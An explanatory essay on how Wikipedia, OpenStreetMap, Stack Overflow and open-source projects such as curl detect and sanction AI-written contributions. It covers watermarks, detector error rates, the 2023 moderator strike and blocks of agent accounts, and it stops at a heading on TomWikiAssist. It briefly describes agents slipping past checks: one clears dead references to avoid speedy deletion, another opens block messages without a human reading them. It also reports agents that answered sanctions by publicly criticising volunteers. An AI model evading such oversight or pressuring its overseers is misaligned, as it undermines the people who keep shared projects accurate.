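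A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, explains that Claude's appears in "low-stakes" choices between words. In a simplified version, a secret key marks half of the possible words at each such choice as favoured, and the model chooses those words more often. Human text would contain favoured words about half the time. The chance of it containing at least 70 favoured words in 100 choices is about one in 25,000. The chance of at least seven in ten is about one in six, so that result proves very little.

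Kanchwala notes in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that short passages and factual ones are therefore difficult to identify. This is a problem for an encyclopedia, where a sentence giving a chemist's name, birthplace and dates leaves a model hardly any choices in which to embed a pattern.

In OpenAI's tests, its watermark detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If 5% of articles carried the watermark, that drop would cut the share of correct flags from 81% to 47%, and the detector would miss five in six watermarked articles. Several editors revising a Wikipedia article could easily change that much of its text without trying to hide anything.

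Volunteers cannot yet rely on these systems. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that Anthropic had not yet published detection tools as of August, and that Claude's mark can appear in human writing that Claude has edited. Even a correct detection would therefore not establish that an editor had broken English Wikipedia's rule, which allows an LLM to make basic copyedits. Nor does a missing watermark show that a human wrote the text, since many models do not add one.

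### AI-assisted roads in OpenStreetMap

On a map, the way a road is drawn can suggest whether a person or software drew it. Mappers represent a road as a line through a series of points called nodes. One person may place many nodes on a bend and few on a straight stretch, while another traces everything roughly. Software that draws roads from satellite images tends to be more regular. *Discerning Undeclared AI-Generated Data in OpenStreetMap* compared Microsoft's AI-generated roads with volunteers' work and found that node density was uniform in the AI-generated roads and varied much more in the volunteers' roads.

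In *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (2025), Andorful, Herfort and colleagues tested whether machine-learning models could use such patterns to recognise AI-assisted roads in OpenStreetMap. They also analysed mappers' discussions and found concerns about poor labelling, loss of local knowledge and corporate influence. The data came from Malaysia and Tanzania, according to *Roads Generated by Artificial Intelligence in OpenStreetMap* (2026), a short review of the research.

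The models did best on benchmark data that was purely human or purely AI-generated. Their accuracy fell on real edits in which people had altered AI-drawn roads, according to *New Paper “Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping”*, an account by HeiGIT, the Heidelberg institute where some of the researchers work. Adding the timing of edits improved the results, but the researchers found timing patterns unstable. A company might upload many roads one year and none the next, so a model that associated AI with a particular period would soon be out of date.

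This decline matters more than the models' success on clean data, because OpenStreetMap's mappers are supposed to correct AI-drawn roads before adding them. After someone has moved half of a road's nodes and connected it to nearby roads, no single label describes who drew it. The models may work best on new AI data that people have hardly edited, where missed errors are also most likely.

An honest source tag identifies AI work far more reliably than geometry does. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* reports that these tags often identify AI-generated buildings, so anyone can find them without a detector. The road study also recommends better tagging. Tags cannot expose someone who wants to conceal an import, but most people who use AI to map roads have no reason to hide it, because OpenStreetMap permits it.

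HeiGIT has since begun to study how people edit AI-drawn roads. In *AI-assisted mapping*, 37 student mappers in Ghana corrected roads that Meta's software had generated. HeiGIT gave some of them the same area, without telling them, to compare their corrections. The researchers aim to develop indicators of which data needs checking, because reviewers increasingly face more than they can examine. Such indicators may be more useful to an overloaded reviewer than knowing whether a person or a machine first drew a road.

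### Why code gives fewer clues

Code offers less room for personal style than an encyclopedia article. The programming language and the project's conventions determine much of the wording, and many projects run formatting tools that give everyone's code the same spacing and line breaks. A careful contributor copies the naming habits of the surrounding files, and so does a coding agent that has read them.

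Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is a poor guide to whether AI wrote a piece of code. Human-written code is often predictable because programmers deliberately solve familiar problems in familiar ways. A detector that treats predictability as a sign of AI may therefore flag a competent human's work. Many bug fixes are also only a few lines long, which is too short for a reliable score.

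Watermarks face the same problem. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system covers code as well as prose. But a watermark relies on choices between interchangeable wordings, and code offers fewer of them. A model can often replace "important" with "significant" in a sentence, but replacing a plus sign with a minus sign changes what a program does. The free choices in code are mostly in comments and the names of new variables, and a three-line fix may contain neither.

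In code, the equivalent of an invented reference is a call to a function that does not exist. Such calls were once a useful clue, but an agent that tests its code will usually remove them before submitting it. Like real sources that do not support a claim, real functions used for the wrong purpose are harder to spot, because a reviewer has to understand the program to find them.

Most of the remaining clues are in the prose around the code. A pull request's description may be far too long for the change, or comments may explain lines that any programmer would understand. Markdown formatting is not a useful clue, because people normally write in it on GitHub. A contributor can also submit generated code with a handwritten one-sentence description, which leaves the maintainer almost nothing to judge except the code.

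## Who decides, and on what evidence

Signs of AI use are seldom conclusive, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept before removing a contribution or excluding its author. On Wikipedia, several volunteers may make that decision together, while an open-source maintainer can make it alone in a minute. On Stack Overflow, the volunteer moderators went on strike because they disagreed with the company about it.

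### From a patroller's suspicion to a noticeboard

Suppose a Wikipedia patroller finds four polished paragraphs on the history of a lighthouse and suspects that an LLM wrote them. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* advises first searching the page's history for the edit that added them. Text from before 2023 is almost certainly human-written, and searches for typical AI phrases turn up old text surprisingly often. The original edit may also contain clearer evidence that later editors removed, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user.

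If the edit is recent enough, the patroller can tag the article as possibly AI-generated and link to the edit so others can check it. The tag adds the article to a public list of suspected cases but doesn't restrict the editor. The guide warns that even an experienced LLM user who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor, though the real number depends on how common AI text is among the pages.

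The patroller can then ask the editor, on their talk page, how they wrote the paragraphs. The answer sometimes settles the matter. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives the example of someone who has created many articles and, when asked, says the articles are AI-generated. Another editor might explain that English is their second language and they had an LLM correct their grammar, which the rules allow. If the reply itself looks generated, the patroller can ask for one in the editor's own words.

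When an editor carries on regardless, the patroller can post standard warnings, which come in four levels of severity, and then report the editor on the administrators' noticeboard for incidents, a page for urgent problems and "chronic, intractable" ones. Anyone who reports an editor there must leave a notice on that editor's talk page; mentioning their username is not enough. Other editors comment, and an administrator can then decide whether to act. Under the rules in a 2023 copy of *Administrators' noticeboard/Incidents*, a program archives any discussion inactive for 72 hours, so a report can lapse without a decision.

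### Why style is not enough for a sanction

Since March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) has required more evidence than "just stylistic or linguistic signs" to justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like LLMs. The guideline recommends considering whether the text complies with Wikipedia's core content policies and what else the editor has done recently.

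In the lighthouse case, an administrator could start by opening the sources. If three of the eight cited works never mention the lighthouse, the text breaks the rule that readers must be able to verify it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the editor has since added similar citations to six other articles despite warnings, the administrator can block the account to prevent more damage. But if all eight sources support the text and the only evidence against the editor is frequent use of the phrase "pivotal moment", the administrator has no good grounds for a block.

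Under the WikiProject AI Cleanup guide, editors should never use an AI detector as their only evidence against someone, though consistently high scores can justify a closer look.

Editors can remove paragraphs when they are nearly certain that an LLM wrote them, but administrators need more evidence to block their author. This difference makes sense because an editor can restore a paragraph from the page's history in seconds, whereas a newcomer who is blocked by mistake may never come back.

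The guideline sets no threshold for failed citations and does not define "recent", so two administrators could reasonably treat the same editor differently. An editor who checks every source in a generated paragraph and denies using AI will probably escape a sanction, but this does fairly little harm to the encyclopedia's accuracy.

### Why a maintainer needs no proof

A maintainer who suspects that an LLM wrote a pull request can close it, since maintainers need no reason to refuse a change. The contributor keeps their account and can use the change in their own copy of the program, as open-source licences allow. If the suspicion is wrong, the project loses one patch and perhaps a promising newcomer, who may never learn that suspected AI use was the reason.

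Open-source communities find it harder to judge an account than a change. In *Policy on suspected AI generated content?*, a discussion on the forum of the Swift programming language, one participant wondered whether some accounts were AI agents that posted only to build up an identity. They thought reporting the posts would be too drastic, because a mistake could hide a lot of real people's contributions. Someone replied that it was better to correct any misinformation first and contact a moderator privately if the posts continued. Another participant admitted that they couldn't prove they were not AI.

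### How the Stack Overflow dispute began

When Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, they wanted to act quickly against accounts as well as posts. The wording of the ban, which still appears in Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), is "dealing with users, rather than individual posts". Moderators could sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the person's answers were otherwise acceptable. The company that runs the site let moderators suspend people for 30 days on a first offence.

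On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and a network of smaller question-and-answer sites, reversed its position. It privately told its moderators to stop using AI detectors as evidence and, in general, to stop suspending people for AI-generated content (Stack Exchange, 2023). The only evidence it would accept was an admission the author volunteered, and moderators were not to ask for one. Obvious leftovers from a chatbot's output, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people who kept posting poor answers, as long as the stated reason was quality.

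The company had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, which it could therefore assume were written by humans. The detectors wrongly flagged 32% of them, give or take six percentage points. The error rate rose to around 50% when a flag from either of two detectors was enough to count a post as AI-written, and fell to about 12% when both had to agree. The company also cited outside research in which detectors misclassified between 45% and 80% of writing by non-native English speakers.

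It then looked for signs of the same bias in moderators' decisions, comparing countries because it had no data on users' native languages. People in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected from how much they used the sites, compared with 1.75 times for people in India and 0.6 times for people in the United States.

These numbers are good evidence against the detectors but much weaker evidence against the moderators. One Stack Overflow moderator said the moderators had known since about the second week that detectors were unreliable, and had not used them as a primary reason for removing anything. Users commenting on the instruction also pointed out that people in some countries might have used ChatGPT more. Only the company could investigate this properly, because only it could match large numbers of accounts to places.

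### The strike and the company's second set of figures

On May 30 the company published a shorter version of the instruction, which moderators said was less restrictive than the one they had to follow. The strike began on June 5. By June 9, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), well over 1,100 people had signed an open letter, including more than 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, called them a "small number of moderators (22%)". Mithical, one of the strikers, replied that they made up most, if not all, of the network's most active moderation teams. Spam and unanswered reports piled up during the strike.

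The strike was about distrust of the company as well as proof. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on an analysis of 2,070 messages about the strike and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. They also objected that the company had stopped publishing its regular archive of the sites' content. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. The researchers had contacted 195 people, so the 14 who agreed to talk may have felt more strongly than most. But their account explains why moderators were unwilling to accept the company's statistics without verification.

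In June the company released more data in Philippe Beaudette's *GPT on the platform*, which focused on people who posted at least three answers in a week. Before moderators could suspend people for using ChatGPT, about 0.4% of these users were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards, about 6.6% were. If all of those suspensions were correct, the suspended users alone should have been posting at least 330 AI-written answers a week. The company estimated that the whole site was receiving only 70 to 100, and concluded that many of the suspensions were probably mistakes.

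The estimate of 70 to 100 AI-written answers a week came from saved drafts. Stack Overflow automatically saves a draft a few seconds after someone stops typing, so an answer pasted in whole tends to leave fewer drafts than one written on the site. The company tracked the ratio of answers with few drafts to answers with many, and by this measure AI-written answers had fallen from about 700 a week early in the year. It could not use drafts to judge individual answers, because many people write their own answers elsewhere and paste them in.

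ChatGPT's users may have changed their habits, which would weaken this argument. Someone who pastes an answer and then spends ten minutes editing it leaves more drafts and looks more like a human author. Beaudette acknowledged that such a change could explain the discrepancy but thought the evidence for it was weak.

The company also reported that it could not substantiate many of the suspensions that people appealed, and that this almost never happened with other kinds of suspension. It emerged in later negotiations that staff had been told almost never to ask moderators why they had acted, so some suspensions may have looked unsupported because nobody asked for the evidence.

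Beaudette linked the suspensions to a 42% fall in the number of frequent answerers since ChatGPT's release. Critics replied that suspending people who copied answers from ChatGPT was no loss to the community, and that the company had measured detectors' errors, not moderators'. The moderators had not measured their own errors either. Their data showed that many of the people they had warned or suspended did not know about the ban, which suggests that a fair number had used AI and did not deny it. Given the company's figures, some suspensions were probably wrong, but nobody knew how many.

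### The settlement and the private list

Three negotiators from each side reached an agreement on August 2, 2023, and the strike ended five days later. Stack Exchange withdrew the May instruction, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under the new interim standard, moderators could act on one strong indicator of AI use or on several weak ones. A strong indicator almost never occurs in human writing, while a weak one is common in AI text but less conclusive. Moderators did not have to file their reasons each time, but had to be able to give them if staff asked. Suspensions would again start with a warning and become longer if the person continued.

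Other terms dealt with the distrust behind the strike. The company promised to keep publishing its data and to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on binding policies for the whole network. It could no longer privately order moderators to take actions that affected ordinary users unless a public policy supported those actions. It also agreed to show a warning about the AI ban to people who pasted text into the answer box, and began testing how well moderators could recognise AI-written posts.

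The list of indicators remained private. The company was willing to publish it, but moderators voted against this because users could learn from it what to remove from a generated answer. Beaudette agreed that the list "could be a road map to defeating them". Moderators, staff and experienced users would propose new indicators and test their accuracy, and a member of staff had to approve each one. Keeping the list separate from the policy also let them update it as models changed without renegotiating the rules.

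One user complained that to everyone else this was "just a secret and empty policy". A suspended user can hardly argue that an indicator was misleading without knowing which one the moderator relied on. Keeping the list secret is defensible mainly because company staff can see both the list and the deleted post, so someone other than the accuser can check the decision. Wikipedia has no company staff in that role, and its volunteers publish their signs of AI writing, where people trying to avoid detection can also read them. Publishing is less risky for Wikipedia because its guideline requires evidence beyond style. Someone who has read the list can remove suspicious phrases, but that doesn't make a cited book support the claim.

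### What applies on Stack Overflow in 2026

The ban was still in force in July 2026. Moderators will probably delete an answer they judge to be AI-written, and its author loses any reputation points earned from it. According to Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, the author may also receive a warning, or a suspension for repeated offences. The public rules do not specify how much proof moderators need, and the interim standard of August 2023 appears to be the last one the company announced.

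Stack Overflow's moderators now have far fewer posts to judge. The site received 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released (Cornelißen 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). Programmers can now put most of their questions to an AI, so the fall is weak evidence about whether the suspensions were justified. But it makes each remaining contributor harder to replace, and it should give moderators more time for each doubtful case.

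In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) announced Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service where coding agents search for solutions and can submit new ones. Each contribution belongs to a human's account and needs approval before publication (InfoQ, 2026). Because the service is meant for AI-written posts, nobody has to prove that AI wrote one, and reviewers can concentrate on whether the solution works.

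### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

A stricter standard of proof protects more people from false accusations but leaves more AI-written work in place. Suppose moderators receive reports about 1,000 answers, each posted by a different person. AI wrote 800 of them, native English speakers wrote 100, and people writing in a second language wrote the other 100. The moderators could accept stylistic signs as proof or insist on stronger evidence. These figures are invented, but they reflect the concern that second-language writing attracts more false suspicion.

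| Standard of proof | AI answers caught | AI answers missed | Native speakers wrongly accused | Second-language writers wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic signs are enough | 720 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Stronger evidence required | 320 | 480 | 1 | 1 |

The stricter standard spares 28 people a false accusation, 24 of whom were writing in a second language, but it misses 400 more AI answers, or about 14 for each person spared. It is therefore worthwhile only if one false accusation does more harm than about 14 missed answers, and the harm of a false accusation depends on the penalty.

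Suppose the penalty is deletion, and that wrongly deleting an answer wastes an hour of its author's work while leaving an AI answer up wastes an average of 15 minutes of readers' time. The stricter standard would then save authors 28 hours but make readers lose 100, so moderators should accept the weaker evidence.

A mistake does much more harm when the penalty is a ban. Suppose each wrongly banned person would have given the site another 20 hours of useful work. Failing to ban an AI user may do less harm than it seems, because moderators can still delete that person's answers. Suppose each of these users posts two more answers, and moderators spend 15 minutes on each answer. The stricter standard then saves 560 hours of useful work and takes 200 more hours of moderators' time, so it is clearly better.

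The best combination in this example is to delete on weaker evidence and ban on stronger evidence. Thirty people would wrongly lose an answer, but only two would wrongly lose their accounts. English Wikipedia similarly requires more evidence for a sanction than for removing text. Stack Overflow's 2023 settlement allows the same kinds of indicator for both but requires a warning before any suspension, so a person wrongly flagged for the first time loses a post but keeps their account.

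Different assumptions could change the answer. A missed AI answer that introduces a security flaw, or a false claim about a living person on Wikipedia, can do far more than 15 minutes' worth of damage. Deletion may also be harsher than it looks. Philippe Beaudette wrote that people whose posts moderators had unfairly deleted seemed to leave almost as often as people who had been suspended. In the example, the stricter standard is also better for deletions if each mistaken deletion loses the project more than about three and a half hours of work.

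There is some evidence that Stack Overflow's ban had benefits and drawbacks. *Unraveling the Impact* compared the site with Reddit before and after the ban and found that answers received more upvotes but fewer people contributed for the first time. The ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison can isolate the ban's effect only if ChatGPT otherwise affected the two sites in much the same way.

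The number of mistakes also depends on how many cases moderators decide. The company would discuss using a detector, human or automated, only if it produced no more than one false positive in 50. It calculated that even this rate would have led to about 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months, which it considered too many.

Three answers in the same suspicious style may be little better as evidence than one, because people keep much the same style from one answer to the next. Stack Exchange warned in its May 2023 instruction that someone whose careful second-language English looks artificial today will probably look artificial again tomorrow. Waiting for several suspicious posts before banning someone is therefore not enough by itself to prevent mistaken bans. A citation that doesn't support its claim, or code that calls a function that doesn't exist, gives the moderator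 evidence beyond style.

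## Removal, blocks and closed submissions

For most people who break a project's AI rules, the only penalty is that a volunteer undoes their edit or closes their pull request. Volunteers usually turn to blocks when an account keeps breaking the rules. A few software projects have restricted all contributors because handling accounts individually took too long.

### Hidden comments and deleted pages

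Wikipedia's mildest sanction applies to discussions. Its talk page guidelines let editors cross out a comment that an LLM obviously wrote, or collapse it under a heading, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a list of the encyclopedia's rules on AI. Anyone can still read the comment, so a mistake does little harm. The other participants benefit most, because they no longer have to get through long generated comments to find the next person's opinion.

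An editor can revert generated text added to an existing article. A new article has no earlier version to restore, so volunteers who review new pages may move it to draft space, an area for unfinished work. Wikipedia's information page on large language models lists LLM output among the few accepted reasons for doing this without discussion, but only if the reviewer can reasonably expect editing to fix the article. Otherwise the usual remedy is deletion, which normally requires agreement in a seven-day discussion (heise online, *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*), so an article generated in a minute can occupy several volunteers for a week.

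In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors added a faster remedy for the worst cases, known as criterion G15. An administrator may delete a page without discussion if it "could only plausibly have been generated by large language models" and apparently nobody gave it a reasonable review. The criterion covers drafts and other pages as well as articles. When editors adopted it, they listed three signs, any one of which was enough:

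- text meant for the chatbot's user;
- references that do not exist and have no innocent explanation, such as a book whose ISBN fails its own check digit;
- citations that make no sense, such as one that leads to a paper on an entirely different subject.

An ordinary dead link does not count, since real pages disappear from the web all the time, and nor do habits of style.

G15 therefore misses most AI-written pages. The information page describes the criterion's signs as "fairly technical" and advises editors not to rely heavily on speedy deletion. Lebleu called the criterion a "band-aid" soon after editors adopted it. It may be even less useful against agents, because an agent that checks its links before saving can remove references that lead nowhere. An administrator could still delete the resulting article, but only after other editors had spent time on it.

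### Removing an editor's work without reviewing it

By July 2026, English Wikipedia had a procedure, called presumptive removal, for dealing with accounts that add AI-generated text to many articles. It lets editors revert a series of edits without reviewing each one, on the presumption that the whole series breaks Wikipedia's rules. The procedure is set out in a deletion guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions.

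Presumptive removal is allowed only when three conditions all hold, one of which concerns the editor. An administrator must have blocked the editor for AI use, even if only from certain pages, or the editor must be inactive or have admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup. If none of these applies, editors on a noticeboard must have agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate.

Blocked contributors must also have had time to appeal, usually about a week, before anyone removes their work, and nobody may remove it while an appeal or discussion is under way.

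The remaining condition is that the edits match, in timing and pattern, other edits that volunteers have judged very likely to be AI-generated. Volunteers therefore have to work out when the editor started using AI. They should leave alone almost anything from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

If the editor is the only significant contributor to an article, a volunteer can propose the whole article for deletion. If nobody removes the notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article. Wikipedia's ordinary version of this process can be used only once per article, but the AI version can be repeated, so the notice may return if someone simply removes it.

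Anyone may reverse a presumptive removal, but whoever does so takes responsibility for the text. They have to check that the sources are reliable and support the text, rewrite it where necessary and, if others still object, win agreement to keep it. An editor can ask an administrator to restore a deleted article so that it can be checked and rewritten. Editors who repeatedly restore text that still breaks the rules are likely to face sanctions.

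Suppose a blocked account added 200 paragraphs, 40 of them good, and a volunteer needs half an hour to check each against its sources. Checking them all would take 100 hours. Reverting them all at a minute each would take a little over three hours but would also remove the 40 good ones. That saves nearly two and a half hours for each good paragraph lost, and anyone can still check and restore a removed paragraph. Reverting therefore seems sensible, although real cases are messier because other people may have since corrected or expanded the text. Wikipedia already had a similar rule for editors with a history of copyright violations.

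The weakest safeguard is the definition of an inactive editor as anyone with no more than five article edits in the last 30 days. A careful volunteer who edits one article every Sunday would qualify, and could return from a holiday to find a year of work removed. To limit this risk, the guideline requires a link to a discussion that clearly justifies the removal, and the edits must match others that are very likely AI-generated. But if volunteers misjudge the first few edits because the editor naturally writes like an LLM, the rest will probably match too, so one mistake can lead to the removal of the person's whole history.

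An agent's account is an easier case. If an LLM has written everything since the account's first edit, nobody has to find the date when the AI use began. The procedure also needs no cooperation from the agent or its operator.

### What Wikipedia's blocks record

An account that continues after warnings is usually blocked next. In October 2025, *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) included an editor's graph showing that the number of edits made by accounts blocked for LLM use was doubling about every 100 days. At that rate, the number would grow more than twelvefold in a year.

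The graph is good evidence that administrators faced a growing problem, but it does not measure how fast AI editing was growing. The number also rises when administrators become more willing to block people or to cite LLM use as the reason, and it may include edits that the blocked people wrote themselves.

Readers of the article asked which policy justified these blocks. One replied that there did not seem to be any apart from G15. Another suggested the general rules against disruptive editing and the expectation that editors be competent. The March 2026 ban on writing articles with LLMs has since given administrators a clearer rule to cite, but they still need more evidence than a suspicious writing style to sanction anyone.

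Vague reasons for blocks were common before LLMs. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) summarises Ryan McGrady's study of more than 20 million entries in English Wikipedia's block log from 2004 to 2024. Most of the blocks were automated and aimed at open proxies, servers that hide where a user is connecting from. Among the rest, McGrady found that blocks had become longer and the stated reasons vaguer, such as "disruption". McGrady interprets this as volunteers giving up some openness for efficiency as their work grew and their numbers fell.

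LLMs can't explain most of a trend that began long before ChatGPT. But administrators now have a practical reason to give more specific reasons for blocks. If an administrator logs only "disruption", other editors will find it harder to show that the account was blocked for AI use, which is one of the grounds for presumptive removal. They may then have to hold a separate discussion before they can clean up. It is also impossible to count how many agents administrators have stopped if the block log doesn't distinguish agents from people using chatbots.

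### OpenStreetMap's zero-hour blocks

Mappers on OpenStreetMap normally raise problems by commenting on a changeset (a batch of edits uploaded together), but the person responsible may never look at the comments. A zero-hour block makes a message hard to miss by stopping the account from editing until its user logs in and opens the message, which comes from the Data Working Group (DWG).

Clifford Snow of the DWG used one on a mapper who had made automated edits without following the code of conduct. The message asked the mapper to document and discuss the plan, give the community time to assess it ("typically 2 weeks"), and use a separate account for the edits. The code sets no minimum period, so the two-week figure gives newcomers an idea of what the DWG expects in practice. Snow did not propose to revert the edits.

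The DWG can also impose a longer block, as it did on an account called DeepScanBot in May 2025. Graeme Fitzpatrick, a DWG moderator, wrote that the account was obviously part of an organised group and was apparently importing data from an unknown source. It had not followed OpenStreetMap's rules for either activity or answered other mappers' questions. The block was for one year, but it was evidently meant to get a reply rather than to punish. Fitzpatrick wrote that it would stay in place until the account answered, and warned of possible further action if the DWG had heard nothing by May 29.

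The block message does not establish whether DeepScanBot was a person, a conventional bot or an agent, whatever its name suggests. The DWG did not need to know, because an undocumented import breaks the rules whoever carries it out. Other mappers need to know where the data came from to judge whether it is accurate and legal to copy.

In February 2026, the DWG placed a second block on an account connected with aiMotive, which develops software for automated driving. Taya Snijder promised to lift the block once the account complied with the rules on organised editing, and did so after it created a wiki page describing its editing and promised to describe its changesets and state its sources better. The account also had to inform mappers in the United States about its work. The block is listed as lasting three hours. Nothing in the message suggests that an AI agent was making the edits.

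A third account, OSM_PGM_TR, also responded to a block with documentation, creating a page about its automated edits and writing a forum post, but the DWG was not satisfied. Fitzpatrick replied with a zero-hour block, *OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*, which said that the account's apparent "walls of AI text" did not count as communicating with other mappers. The block asked again for the source of the data and set a deadline of July 19, 2026 for the explanations.

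This account may not have been an agent either, since a person who struggles to write English could have produced the same text with a chatbot. Fitzpatrick's objection is reasonable in both cases, because the DWG asks for documentation to give other mappers the facts they need, and one of the most important was still missing. An LLM can fill in every heading of a plan, so the DWG has to check whether the plan answers its specific questions.

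A zero-hour block has a similar weakness. It works well against a simple upload script, which stops until a person logs in to find out why. An agent that can use a browser might open the block message itself and carry on without any human having read it.

### Closing pull requests and restricting submissions

Closing a pull request is a maintainer's equivalent of a revert, except that the change never entered the project. Maintainers don't need a special reason to close one, and the contributor can usually open another immediately. On GitHub, maintainers can also lock the conversation to stop outsiders from commenting, which helps if an agent keeps replying. If the account continues elsewhere in the project, the project's owners can block it from all their repositories.

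Blocking accounts one by one becomes impractical when many of them send poor work. GitHub therefore also lets projects restrict comments and pull requests for up to six months. A project can shut out accounts created within the last day, everyone who has not contributed before, or everyone except collaborators. Each person shut out loses only the chance to contribute to that one project.

curl's bug bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In May 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would immediately ban anyone whose report its team judged to be AI slop. Bad reports kept coming from other people. Fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, which removed the reward for reports without excluding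 anyone from submitting them.

Curl's rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability. A generated report with a 5% chance of being right was therefore worth about $57 to its sender. Even a 1% chance was worth more than $11, which could easily exceed the cost of generating the report. The curl developers had to investigate every report. Ending the bounty removed the chance of a reward for everyone, including people the project could not identify, whereas a ban removed it for only one account.

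In spring 2026 Stenberg reported that the junk had largely stopped, but good security reports, most of them made with AI's help, were arriving so often that handling them took hours a day. AI models were getting better at finding real bugs, and reports to QEMU also rose sharply that spring, so better models probably explain much of the increase in good reports. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were sending bad ones, but it did not reduce the developers' workload, because plenty of people will look for bugs without being paid.

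### What a sanction does to an agent

Sanctions can repair damage, prevent an account from doing more (which criminologists call incapacitation), or discourage people from doing the same thing again (deterrence). Volunteers rarely have to separate these effects when they deal with a person, because a newcomer whose edit is reverted may well understand the reason and stop. With an unattended agent, a sanction can have one of these effects without the others.

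| Measure | Damage it repairs | What it prevents | When it might change the operator's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverting an edit or deleting a page | The published text or data | Nothing by itself | If the operator checks what happened to the work |
| Zero-hour block | None | Edits until someone, or something, opens the message | If a person reads it |
| Longer block | None | Edits from one account | If the operator wants to keep using the account |
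| Closing submissions to outsiders | None | Submissions from every outside account | If the operator wants to contribute enough to earn access |
| Ending a reward | None | Nothing directly | If the operator was doing it for the money |

Editors can remove a false sentence no matter who added it, and they don't have to find an agent's operator first. But an agent can add sentences faster than volunteers can check them. Presumptive removal reduces the checking required, so it may matter more for dealing with agents than any individual block.

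A block on an agent takes effect immediately, even if its operator is not paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 30 edits a day and an administrator blocks it after three days, but its operator checks the logs only once a week. When the operator finds out four days later, the block has prevented 120 edits, assuming the agent has not continued from a new account.

Deterrence is much less reliable. The company that trained the underlying model does not retrain it because a Wikipedia administrator blocked one account. The blocked agent may keep notes of the block and avoid the site in future, but a second agent started from the same instructions won't have those notes unless its operator supplies them. A person who has spent years building a reputation may dread losing it, but an agent with a two-week-old account has very little to lose, as does its operator, who may have spent five minutes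 setting up the agent.

The operator therefore has to notice the sanction and care about it. The people behind aiMotive's account evidently did both, since the account documented its work and promised to do better. Someone who left an agent running as an experiment might see a block as an interesting result, and so might the operator of TomWikiAssist, which Wikipedia's editors blocked. Operators who never read the logs will learn nothing from an explanation, however clear it is.

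A long series of warnings is harder to justify when an account appears to be unattended. Wikipedia's four levels of warning give a person several chances to understand the rules before losing access. But an agent making 30 edits a day can make another 120 if an administrator blocks it only after four daily warnings that nobody reads. Posting one warning is still worthwhile because an agent that reads its talk page might obey it, but waiting for the other three mostly gives an unresponsive agent time to do more damage.

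Blocking accounts sooner would also mean blocking more humans by mistake, which is a good reason to make blocks easy to lift. The DWG's handling of aiMotive is a decent model. The block had no fixed length, the message explained what the account had to do, and the DWG lifted the block once the account had complied. Such a block prevents further harm from an account whose operator is absent, while an operator who is paying attention loses little. Whoever lifts the block still has to decide whether the answers come from someone who will take responsibility for the edits, and OSM_PGM_TR's pages of apparently generated text show how difficult that can be.

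## Appeals, complaints and the person behind the agent

A blocked account normally regains access by appealing, and these communities designed their appeals processes for people. In February and March 2026, two agents responded to sanctions by publicly criticising the volunteers involved. In both cases, the operator gave an explanation only after the dispute had attracted attention.

### How a blocked person appeals

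Most people blocked from Wikipedia can still edit their own talk page, where they can post an unblock request for a different administrator to review. Anyone who has lost access to the talk page can use a separate ticket system. According to Wikipedia's guide to appealing a block, people commonly have to show that they understand what they did wrong and promise not to do it again. Administrators usually refuse appeals against very short blocks and let the blocks expire. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, other editors can also ask for a review if they think an administrator imposed a block improperly.

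On OpenStreetMap, the Data Working Group explains what it wants in the block message, and the mapper replies to the group. Anyone who still disagrees can appeal to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's board. A suspended Stack Overflow user can reply to the moderator's message or write to the company, which can overturn a suspension.

Suppose an administrator blocks a student for repeatedly pasting a chatbot's paragraphs into articles on village churches. The student might explain that they had trusted the chatbot's references, and promise to work from the sources. An administrator who lifts the block can check the student's next ten edits and restore the block if they are no better. Trusting the promise is not very risky, because the person who makes it will also make those edits. Someone blocked by mistake has nothing to promise, but still has to explain how they wrote the text.

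### TomWikiAssist

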